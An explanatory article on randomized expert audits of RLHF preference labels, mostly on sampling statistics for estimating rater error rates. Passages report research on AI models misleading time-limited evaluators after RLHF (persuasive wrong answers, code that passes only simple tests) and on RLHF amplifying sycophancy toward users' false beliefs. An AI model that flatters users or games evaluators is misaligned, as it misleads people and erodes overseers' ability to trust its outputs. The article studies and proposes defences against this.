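# Randomized deep audits of preference labels

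## What a deep audit of preference labels is

A language model first learns to predict text, and later training shifts it towards answers that people find useful and acceptable. Part of that later training uses comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label, and the person who makes it, usually for pay and within minutes, is a rater. Training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI models now supply some of the comparisons too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown.

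A deep audit is a slow second judgement of an item that already has a label. The auditor is an expert who has much more time than the original rater had, and often has sources or tools too. In a randomized deep audit, items are selected at random, each with a known probability called the audit rate. The aim is to use a small number of slow judgements to learn about a very large number of quick ones.

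### From one comparison to a trained model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) includes a typical item, a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. Answer A explains, clumsily, that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that the association passed to Lucifer. Answer B says that Lucifer is a planet and that only the sun and the moon outshine it, but doesn't answer the question. A is better, but B is shorter and sounds more confident, so a hurried rater could easily pick it.

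*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference item as a prompt *x*, two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a label *Z* that is 1 if the rater picks *y*₁. In the paper's model, a rater either judges an item carefully and picks *y*₁ with probability *p*, or flips a coin. If *a* is the attentive share, the fraction of items the rater judges carefully, then the rater picks *y*₁ with probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)/2.

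The labels then train a reward model, a second model that learns to give every answer a score *r*. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ to 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice. If careful raters prefer answer A 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2. If raters choose at random on a fifth of the items, A wins only 82% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1.5, though A still has the higher score.

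An error that careful raters share, by contrast, moves *p* itself, and the last step of training can enlarge it. In that step the developer adjusts the policy, the language model in training, to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*βr*) and rescales, where *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that when a user states a mistaken belief, careful raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 73% of the time, which is a score gap of 1. A model that originally agreed with the mistake in 20% of its answers will agree in 40% of them at *β* = 1, and in 83% at *β* = 3.

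Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models lean this way. They wrote false beliefs into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The prompts were artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about everyday use, but the mechanism seems sound.

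Random label errors also damage reward models, and the standard test barely detects it. Wu flipped labels at random in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a small model, and flipping 33% halved it in a larger one. Developers usually watch a model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer, but flipping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers who rely on accuracy therefore get little warning of bad labels, which is a good reason to inspect the labels themselves.

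### What a few minutes leave out

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators averaged just under a minute per comparison, excluding idle pauses. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds per pair to compare long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Specialist work can also have a time limit. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal tasks, asked evaluators to stop at 20 minutes per judgement even if they felt they needed more, and let them skim documents of over 100 pages.

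A rater can spot some errors in a minute by reading the answer. Others only show up after specific checks, such as reading the whole source, looking up a quotation or running the program on an awkward input. A rater who doesn't have time for those checks falls back on how the answer sounds, and trying harder will not help much. An auditor with an hour has time to do them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what happens when a model trains against hurried judgements. They used two small models of the time. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which option was right, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to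 decide whether a program worked. The trusted score came from people who had no time limit. They had settled the right answers to the questions and written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem. In a pilot, the students averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Time limit | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
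|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; a reward model of general preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators' error rate was close to chance even before RLHF. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so reduced effort does not explain the rise.

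The study was influential, but its account of the cause has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding what they consider major bugs in its code. The training runs cut the passages so short that they estimate 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. A policy trained under these conditions learns to be persuasive because it cannot learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer appeared to game the reward. They re-ran only this one of the three set-ups and did not use human evaluators.

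So the table is best read as a record of how often people with little time accept persuasive wrong answers. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general worry. In its experiments, RLHF pushed the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating above 80%, and on a benchmark called Marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. Wen and colleagues' warning that "spot-checking might be insufficient" still holds despite the criticism, because developers who look over a few examples can also be fooled by answers that look right. A senior person who only glances at an answer is working under the same conditions as the rater who got it wrong, so an audit helps mostly by allowing more time.

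### Where the idea comes from

Spending an hour on every item is impractical, and AI safety researchers were considering how to ration slow judgement before preference labels became standard in chatbot training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy its user would be after having "spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". That check is too slow for routine use in training, so the robot is trained on quicker substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposes stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining "limited calls to the true objective function" with a less accurate signal that is easier to obtain and can be used often. In one version, "the reward is visible on a random subset of the timesteps or episodes", and the first experiment the paper suggests reveals it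 on a random 10% of episodes.

A footnote there credits an informal essay on AI Control, the blog of the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano developed a closely related idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay now on the explanatory site Arbital. It describes an automated system that "consults a human with a very small probability", say 0.001%, before each action. Otherwise, the system predicts what the human would have said and acts on the prediction. Because consultations are so rare, the human can spend minutes or hours on each one, and one person could oversee thousands of machines while "carefully reviewing only a few decisions each day".

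The order of events makes this more than a way to save money. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the method as "labelling a random subset of data and using it as online training data", with the items chosen after the system has already decided about them. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave noticeably differently on the reviewed cases, so good behaviour on those cases is evidence about the rest. The same reasoning applies to audits of preference labels, but there a rater stands between the policy and the careful judge, and the rater must not be able to predict the draw either.

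### Three checks on a rater

A gold item is an item with a known answer that the developer mixes, unmarked, into a rater's work. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which collected comparisons of answers about long videos, used trivial gold questions for 10% of its items and discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed. Gold items are inexpensive because the developer can use one answer key for every rater. But passing an easy one only shows that the rater was paying attention, and hard ones are difficult to write.

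A duplicate item goes to the same rater twice. Checking whether the two labels match requires no answer key or expert, which is why Liu and colleagues favour self-consistency for monitoring raters when no true label exists. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, so the check will miss that bias.

A deep audit proper is an expert re-review of a random fraction of the real work. Of the three checks, only this one compares ordinary labels with a better-informed judgement of the same items, and it is by far the most expensive. Suppose a project has 100,000 labels at just under a minute each, or about 1,600 hours of rating. Auditing 1% of them at an hour each adds 1,000 hours of expert time.

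An auditor does better to judge an item afresh than to have raters justify their choices and read the justifications, even if that would cost less. In an experiment by Wu, fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices, but in a fifth of the trials the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice in 91% of those trials, and their reasons for choices they had not made were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. The page hid the other answer, so the experiment was partly a test of memory, but a fluent reason is still poor evidence of a careful judgement.

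### What an audit is for

Developers can want three things from an audit. One is an estimate of the error rate in the whole set of labels. For this, the sample has to be random and the auditor should not know the rater's choice, but the raters need not know that anyone is checking.

However good its statistics, an audit deters raters only if they know that audits happen and that a bad result will have consequences for them, but not which items will be checked.

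The remaining purpose is to correct the training signal, but a small random audit does very little of this directly. If one label in five is wrong in the project above, the 1% audit repairs about 200 of the 20,000 wrong labels. To correct more, the developer must apply what the audit found to the unaudited items, for example by giving some kinds of label less weight when training the reward model. Or the developer can run a targeted audit, which picks items that look suspect instead of relying on chance alone. Some labels matter more than others. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest, the small reward model's preference changed on 40% of pairs, against 23% when the reversed labels were the clear-cut ones. But a targeted audit gives a bad estimate of the dataset's error rate unless the analyst corrects for how the items were chosen, because suspect items don't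 represent the whole dataset.

### When the auditor disagrees

If the auditor picks A and the label is B, the rater may have been careless, which Liu and colleagues model as a coin flip. Such errors are independent across raters, so extra labels on the same item tend to average them out. Gold items and duplicates can both identify the careless raters.

The rater may instead have made an error that most careful raters would make in the same few minutes, such as trusting an invented statistic or favoring an answer because it flatters the user. Collecting more labels or replacing the rater won't help, because most new raters would make the same error, and the extra labels would make the wrong choice look more reliable. The auditor's hour is needed mainly for these errors, and the auditor can usually point to something checkable, such as a source that does not exist.

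A rater and an auditor can also disagree without either being wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both answers are correct or both are incorrect. People also read the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each of them can be careful and consistent and still disagree with the auditor. The remedy, if there is one, is clearer instructions or a reward model that allows for different tastes.

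A raw count of disagreements mixes all of this together. If careful people split 70 to 30 on an item, a careful rater and a careful auditor who judge it independently will disagree 42% of the time. A rater who flips a coin will disagree with the same auditor only slightly more often, 50% of the time.

The categories are also not always easy to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who have no opinion on an item but answer because the form requires it. In the data, these answers look like carelessness, though the rater may have tried. In the data the researchers examined, inconsistent raters' answers leaned in a particular direction instead of splitting evenly, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

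## Sampling theory: how many checks bound the error rate

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that every audited item has one right answer and that the auditor finds it. Each label is then either right or wrong, and the error rate *e* is the share of labels in the dataset that are wrong.

The formulas also work only if the labels are drawn at random. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a guide from the US government's audit office, requires that every item have a known, nonzero chance of selection. It contrasts this with haphazard selection, such as inspecting the gas shells closest to a bunker's entrance. Checking the first 500 labels in a file is also haphazard selection.

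### When the auditor finds no errors

Suppose the auditor checks *n* labels and all of them are right. Each draw had a chance of 1 − *e* of producing a correct label, so the chance of a completely clean sample was (1 − *e*)^*n*. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives solves

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

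At 95% confidence, 59 clean checks bound the error rate at 5%, 299 at 1% and 598 at 0.5%. For a small error rate *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* clean checks bound the error rate at roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% confidence describes how the procedure performs over repeated samples. If exactly 5% of the labels are wrong, about one in every 20 samples of 59 labels will still contain no errors, and a developer who draws such a sample will underestimate the error rate.

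Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If an auditor notices only 80% of wrong labels, 59 clean checks bound the error rate at 6.2% rather than 5%.

The zero-error bound has limited use for preference labels because samples with no errors will be rare. With 10% of labels wrong, an auditor would get 59 clean checks about once in 500 attempts. Even a dataset with an error rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-check test for a 1% bound only 22% of the time. A developer who plans on a clean sample therefore needs an error rate well below the bound.

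### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a randomly drawn label has a one in ten chance of being wrong, whether the dataset holds ten thousand labels or ten million. Size matters only because the auditor doesn't check the same label twice. After a wrong label is drawn, the next is slightly less likely to be wrong, so the sample's error rate tends to be a little closer to the dataset's than it would be with independent draws.

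UBC's *Sampling from Finite Populations*, a university lecture, derives the size of the effect. For an error rate, the standard error of the estimate from *n* checks in a dataset of *N* labels is

√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

The second square root is the finite-population correction. For 865 checks out of 100,000 labels it is 0.996, so ignoring it barely changes the result. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* recommends the correction when the sample is more than 5% of the population. Estimating a 10% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes 464 checks for 1,000 labels, 796 for 10,000, 857 for 100,000 and 864 for a million.

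A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to choose the size of an audit. Auditing 1% of labels means ten checks for a batch of a thousand, which is nearly useless, and ten thousand checks for a batch of a million, which is usually more than necessary.

### When the auditor finds some errors

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends Clopper and Pearson's exact interval (1934). If the auditor finds *k* errors in *n* checks, the lower end of a 95% interval is the error rate at which *k* or more errors would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Ten errors in 100 checks give an interval from 4.9% to 17.6%.

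The simpler textbook interval is the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable when errors are few. For one error in 100 checks, the textbook interval runs from −1% to 3%, while the exact interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. For small batches, Klie and colleagues replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which accounts for the pool shrinking as items are drawn.

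The textbook formula is still good enough for planning. To estimate a rate near *e* within a margin *m*, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*)/*m*²

checks. For *e* = 10% and *m* = 2 points, that is 865. The exact interval needs somewhat more. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 3,458. The awkward part is that the developer has to guess *e* before the audit, and a low guess leaves the interval too wide. At a true rate of 20%, a 2-point margin takes 1,537 checks.

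Many annotation projects check far fewer. Klie and colleagues calculate that, in a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 10%, 100 checks give a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points and 200 checks give 3.75. They found only a few published datasets that reported an error rate, and none of those gave a confidence interval.

### A budget for 100,000 labels

In a project with 500 raters and 100,000 labels, at 2 minutes per label, the rating takes about 3,300 hours. At 45 minutes per audit, it takes about 650 hours to estimate a 10% error rate to within 2 percentage points. The audits therefore add about a fifth to the hours, and more than that to the cost, because experts are paid more than raters.

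| What the audit establishes, at 95% confidence | Audits | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5%, if every check is clean | 59 | 44 |
| Error rate below 1%, if every check is clean | 299 | 224 |
| Error rate near 10%, within 2 points | 865 | 649 |
| Error rate near 10%, within 1 point | 3,458 | 2,594 |
| Each of 500 raters below 5%, if every check is clean | 29,500 | 22,125 |

The audit in the last row takes the most hours because it bounds each rater's error rate separately. An audit of 865 labels includes fewer than two from the average rater, so it provides almost no information about individual raters. To bound each rater's error rate, the auditor needs 59 clean checks per rater, which take nearly seven times as many hours as the rating did. The finite-population correction does help here. Each rater has only 200 labels on average, so 51 clean checks are enough to show that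 fewer than ten of the 200 are wrong, but those checks still take about 19,000 hours in total.

Even 59 checks per rater would not reliably separate good raters from bad ones. A good rater with a 2% error rate would have only a 30% chance of passing all 59 without an error. And if all 500 raters had error rates of exactly 5%, about 24 of them would pass by luck. Deep audits are therefore a very expensive way to grade individual raters, though they can estimate the quality of a whole dataset at an affordable price.

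### Errors that cluster by rater

Klie and colleagues' method assumes that errors are independent, an assumption they say needs more study because errors may depend on the annotator or the text. This assumption is stronger than necessary for a simple random draw from a finished dataset, because which labels are wrong is already determined and only the draw is random. Ten thousand wrong labels give the same distribution of audit results whether 50 raters or 500 produced them.

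Clustering matters when the auditor samples raters rather than individual labels. Suppose 50 of the 500 raters choose labels by coin flip and get half of them wrong, while the other 450 get 5.6% wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%. An auditor might prefer to pick 20 raters at random and check 43 labels from each, perhaps because each rater worked on one subject and the auditor could learn the subjects one at a time. But the estimate would then depend heavily on how many of the 20 were coin-flippers.

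Under a standard approximation, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of checks per group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. In this example *ρ* is about 0.2 and the factor is about 9, so the 860 checks are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones, and the margin is about 6 points instead of 2. A similar problem arises when an audit checks several comparisons from one conversation or several labels on one prompt. Klie and colleagues advise sampling larger units in such cases, for example whole sentences when the annotators marked phrases within them.

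Clustering also matters when the developer wants to predict the quality of next month's labels. If different raters produce those labels, the number of raters in the audit limits how accurate the prediction can be, however many labels the auditor checks.

### Auditing some labels more often than others

In a stratified audit, the developer divides the labels into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's error rate by its share of the dataset. One small example is *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking. Each label had two sources of evidence, which agreed on 62.3% of the test clips and differed on the other 37.7%. A human listener found the labels 99.3% accurate in the first group and 93.5% accurate in the second, so the weighted accuracy is 97.1%.

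The listener checked 197 clips and got three wrong. These errors were discovered because all seven of the project's labellers contradicted the listener in the same direction. The listener's error rate was therefore 1.5%, about half the rate that the audit was measuring, so auditing good labels requires a very accurate auditor.

Stratifying saves some checks if the groups have different error rates. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are close calls with 30% of labels wrong, and the other 80,000 have 5% wrong. For a 2-point margin, a simple random audit needs 865 checks, and a stratified audit with the same audit rate in both groups needs 769. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation, √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the group's error rate. This split needs 680 checks, with 234 for the close calls and 446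 for the rest. The saving is modest, and the better reason to stratify is to guarantee enough checks in a small group that matters. If 2% of the prompts are medical, a simple random audit of 865 will include only about 17 of them.

Inverse-propensity weighting extends this to any set of known audit rates. The analyst counts each detected error 1/*π* times, where *π* is that label's chance of being audited. An erroneous label enters the total with probability *π*, so on average it counts once.

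A targeted audit can still estimate the overall error rate if each error is weighted by the inverse of its label's chance of being checked. Suppose a model marks 10,000 of 100,000 labels as suspect, and that 4,000 of the suspect labels and 6,000 of the others are wrong. The auditor checks 5% of the suspect labels and 0.5% of the others, and on average finds 200 errors in 500 checks and 30 errors in 450. The raw error rate is 24%, far above the true rate of 10%. Counting each error among the suspect labels 20 times and each error among the others 200 times gives 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000 wrong labels, which is 10% of the total.

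The weights make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the number of errors found. Each of those 30 errors stands for 200 labels, so finding 25 or 35 instead would move the estimate by one percentage point. Weighting also can't account for labels that had no chance of being audited, which is why GAO's guide requires a nonzero chance for every item.

### Stopping early

The formulas so far assume that the developer fixed the number of checks in advance. An auditor who finds many errors in the first 50 checks, or none in the first 200, will want to stop early, and the formulas aren't valid for an audit stopped that way.

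Suppose a developer wants to show that the error rate is below 5%. Any of three results would be enough if the developer had chosen that test beforehand: 59 checks with no errors, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. A developer who instead tries the tests in turn and stops at the first success has three chances to pass, so a dataset with exactly 5% errors passes about 9% of the time.

A confidence sequence lets auditors decide after each check whether to stop or continue. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the idea to election audits, where officials compare randomly drawn ballots with the reported result. It proves that officials can certify the result as soon as the interval supports it, or keep sampling for more assurance, without exceeding the chosen risk. A label audit can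 work the same way, but its interval will be somewhat wider than a fixed plan would give for the same number of checks.

If the developer only wants to accept or reject a batch, acceptance sampling needs even fewer checks. The developer chooses an error rate that is good enough, one that is unacceptable, and how much risk of a wrong decision to tolerate at each. Klie and colleagues simulated such plans on two older language datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. Their strict plan treated a 1% error rate as good enough and 3% as unacceptable.

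The first dataset, CoNLL 2003, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences. A fixed-sample plan needed 585 checks, while a sequential plan, which decided after each check whether to continue, needed 92 on average and rejected the data almost every time. The second dataset, a set of IMDB film reviews, had a 2% error rate, which fell between the two limits. The fixed plan needed 682 checks and the sequential plan 462, and the verdicts were inconclusive. Sequential plans save the most checks when the answer is obvious, but they give the developer only a rough estimate of the error rate along with the verdict.

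### Adding cheap model judgements

A language model can check all 100,000 labels for very little money, but its verdicts are not reliable enough to treat as the truth. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that the model flags 70% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 11.5% of the dataset. With 100,000 verdicts, the sampling margin is only 0.2 points, so the developer would have a precise estimate that is 1.5 points too high.

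Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small expert sample to measure the model's bias and subtract it. Let *y* be 1 if the expert finds a label wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the model's guess at *y*. The estimate is

*ê* = (average of *f* over all *N* labels) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* audited labels).

In the example, the second average will be about −1.5 points, which brings 11.5% back to 10%. The 95% interval is *ê* ± 1.96 × √(*σ*²(*y* − *f*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*), where *σ*² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Since *N* is huge, the width depends mainly on how much the model's mistakes vary. A bad model widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

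A bad enough model can make the interval wider than the expert checks alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's guesses by a weight *λ*, which the analyst tunes to the data, so a useless model gets a weight near zero. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this result into a planning rule. The model reduces the number of expert checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between *f* and *y*. They show how to calculate that correlation from the error rate and the model's rates of correct flags and correct passes.

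For the model above, the squared correlation is 0.37, so the audit needs about 540 expert checks instead of 865, or about 405 hours instead of 650. Without the tuned weight, it would need about 720 checks. A weaker model, which flags half the wrong labels and a tenth of the right ones, would cut the number of checks by only 12% with the tuned weight and would raise it to about 1,330 without it.

Accuracy is a poor guide to these savings. The better model is right about 92.5% of the labels, but calling every label correct would be right about 90% of the time. The saving also shrinks when errors are rare. If only 1% of labels were wrong, the same model would flag about seven good labels for every bad one, and the saving would drop to 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same pattern with a related correction, which improves most on human checks alone when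 the rate being estimated is near one half.

Combining expert labels with model predictions has saved varying numbers of labels in scientific studies. To reach the same conclusion as with expert labels alone, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels instead of 449 in a study of spiral galaxies, 316 instead of 799 in a study of proteins, and 764 instead of 900 in a study of gene expression. Models that judge text may help less. In simulations with 1,000 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a squared correlation below about 0.2 between model and human labels increases the effective number of human labels by a factor of less than 1.25. The paper proposes 0.4 as a rule-of-thumb minimum. Adding more model judges doesn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates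 that 32 model judges are worth a median of between about 4 and 6.5 humans.

Two conditions are easy to break. The model must not have learned from the audited labels, or its errors on them will look too small and, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the interval will be too narrow. The expert sample must also be current. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined model judges as the AI agents they judged changed between versions. On a software benchmark, correcting the judges with error rates measured on an old version increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons. A developer who changes the policy that writes the answers will probably need new audits.

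The model can also help to choose what the expert checks. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, set each item's audit rate *π* in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it, and correct for the unequal rates with inverse-propensity weighting:

*ê* = average over all *N* labels of [*f* + (*y* − *f*) × *ξ*/*π*],

where *ξ* is 1 if the expert audits the label and 0 if not. With equal audit rates, this is the prediction-powered estimate again. In their best case, Zrnic and Candès saved over 80% of the labels that the classical method needed, on data from opinion research, the census and protein science.

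That result depends on the model's uncertainty scores being high where its predictions are likely to be wrong. The variance includes a term (*y* − *f*)² × (1/*π* − 1) for each label. If the model is confidently wrong about a label with an audit rate *π* of 0.1%, the term is 999. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that poor uncertainty scores can produce very noisy estimates. A model judge might confidently make the same errors that raters share, such as trusting an invented statistic, so a developer would be wise to set a minimum audit rate for every label.

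### From estimating errors to removing them

All of these methods estimate how many labels are wrong but leave most of the wrong ones in place. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for correcting the dataset. The developer picks a tolerable error rate *ε* and a risk *α*, and the method returns a mixture of cheap and expert labels in which, with probability at least 1 − *α*, at most a fraction *ε* are wrong. The cheap labels can come from an AI model or crowd workers, so ordinary preference labels would qualify.

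Each cheap label needs an uncertainty score. The expert first labels a small random sample. For every possible cut-off *u*, the developer uses this sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the errors that would remain if the dataset kept all cheap labels with uncertainty up to *u*. The audit rates can be unequal, again with inverse-propensity weights. The bound can come from a normal approximation or from a method that also holds for small samples, such as the one in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). The developer then finds the lowest score at which the bound exceeds *ε*, sends every item at or above that score to the expert, and keeps the cheap labels below it.

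The proof starts from the fact that the number of remaining errors can only grow as the cut-off rises, so there is a true point *u*\* at which it first exceeds *ε*. The method fails only if it picks a cut-off above *u*\*, which requires the upper bound at *u*\* to be lower than the true error there. The bound is constructed so that this happens with probability at most *α*. The guarantee therefore needs only the bound at *u*\* to hold, although the developer calculates thousands of bounds. It assumes nothing about the data or the quality of the uncertainty scores, though poor scores mean more work for the expert.

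With the target error rate *ε* set at 5%, Candès and colleagues avoided 14% of the expert labels on the political bias of news articles, 18% on misinformation, 28% on headlines about global warming and 60% on the ImageNet photographs. The text tasks used GPT-4o, a model from 2024 whose labels alone were wrong 19–38% of the time. Sending each news article to the more suitable of two models raised the share of expert labels avoided on political bias from 14% to 42%. A simpler rule, accepting the model's label whenever its reported uncertainty was below 10%, avoided 63% of the expert labels on the headlines but left 10% of the headlines wrongly labeled, twice the target.

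These savings are relative to having an expert label everything, which would take 75,000 hours for the 100,000-label project, so a 60% saving still leaves 30,000 hours. Starting from raters with a 10% error rate is easier than starting from GPT-4o, but reducing that rate to 5% still requires an expert to correct at least 5,000 labels. At 45 minutes per deep audit, that takes 3,750 hours, more than the original rating took, even with a perfect guide to which labels are wrong. The guarantee is therefore mostly useful for deep audits of small, valuable subsets. For the whole dataset, estimating the error rate takes far less expert time than repairing the labels.

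### What a low average leaves open

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 labels, or 0.1%, reward dangerous advice, such as a wrong drug dose. An audit of 865 labels will miss all of them 42% of the time. Bounding the rate of such errors at 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find none, or about 2,250 hours.

If the developer knows where the dangerous labels can occur, stratifying greatly reduces the checking needed. If only 5,000 of the prompts concern medicine, 149 checks in that group that find no dangerous label take about 110 hours and bound the group's rate at 2%, or 100 labels. The bound does not cover the other 95,000 labels, and a developer who failed to foresee a kind of serious error will not have made a group for it.

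Financial auditors have an easier problem because they can see the size of each transaction before they check it. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) weights transactions by their reported value, so that the audit bounds the misstated share of the money rather than the share of entries that are wrong. Preference labels don't come with a comparable measure of how much each error matters. A developer could weight prompts by their subject or by how often users ask something similar, but these weights are guesses about harm, and the usefulness of the bound depends on their accuracy.

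The average also doesn't show whether the errors lean one way. Ten thousand careless errors and ten thousand that all favour flattery give the same 10% error rate, but they affect a reward model very differently. The auditor can classify each error, but 865 checks at that rate yield only about 87 errors, so any breakdown by type has a margin of around 10 points. A developer who mainly wants to know whether the errors lean one way should plan the audit around the number of errors it will find.

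## Statistical theory when experts and raters can reasonably disagree

Many comparisons have no single right answer, so an error rate is meaningless for them. Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, in which the prompt asks for the history of the bed. Both answers trace it from simple platforms through canopies to adjustable beds, and the researchers thought it unclear which was better.

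Disagreements are still informative across many items, because an attentive rater will usually agree with a careful expert more often than a rater who chooses at random. The size of this difference depends on the items.

### From agreement to attention

Suppose that a careful rater picks the first answer with probability *p*, that the auditor picks it with probability *p*ₑ, and that they judge independently. They agree if both pick the first answer or both pick the second, which happens with probability

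*pp*ₑ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*ₑ) = ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)(2*p*ₑ − 1).

A rater who flips a coin agrees with the auditor half the time, whatever the auditor thinks. So if the rater judges a share *a* of the items carefully (η in the paper) and flips a coin on the rest, the probability of agreement is

(1 + *ac*)/2, where *c* = (2*p* − 1)(2*p*ₑ − 1).

The same formula holds for a set of items if *c* is the average over the set, called the clarity of the items. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every item, clarity is 0.16. If they split 90 to 10, clarity is 0.64 and a fully attentive rater agrees with the auditor 82% of the time.

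The agreement rate determines only the product of *a* and *c*. An auditor who agrees with a rater on 68% of items could have a fully attentive rater (*a* = 1) and vague items (*c* = 0.36), or a rater who answers at random on 60% of items (*a* = 0.4) and clear items (*c* = 0.9). The auditor needs an estimate of clarity to distinguish these cases.

### How many audits it takes to judge one rater

Liu and colleagues suggest a target of 95% attention and a penalty for raters at 80% or below. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a rater whose attentive share is 80%, and an 80% chance of passing one at 95%. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the agreement rates of these two raters, the usual approximation for the number of audits is

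*n* = [1.645√(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)) + 0.842√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁))]² / (*q*₁ − *q*₀)².

| Clarity | Agreement at 80% attention | Agreement at 95% attention | Audits per rater | Expert hours at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 92.8% | 137 | 103 |
| 0.44 | 67.6% | 70.9% | about 1,220 | about 910 |
| 0.3 | 62.0% | 64.3% | 2,853 | 2,140 |

If the developer instead limits false alarms about good raters to 5% and accepts an 80% chance of catching the careless rater, the audit counts in the first and last rows become 114 and 2,830.

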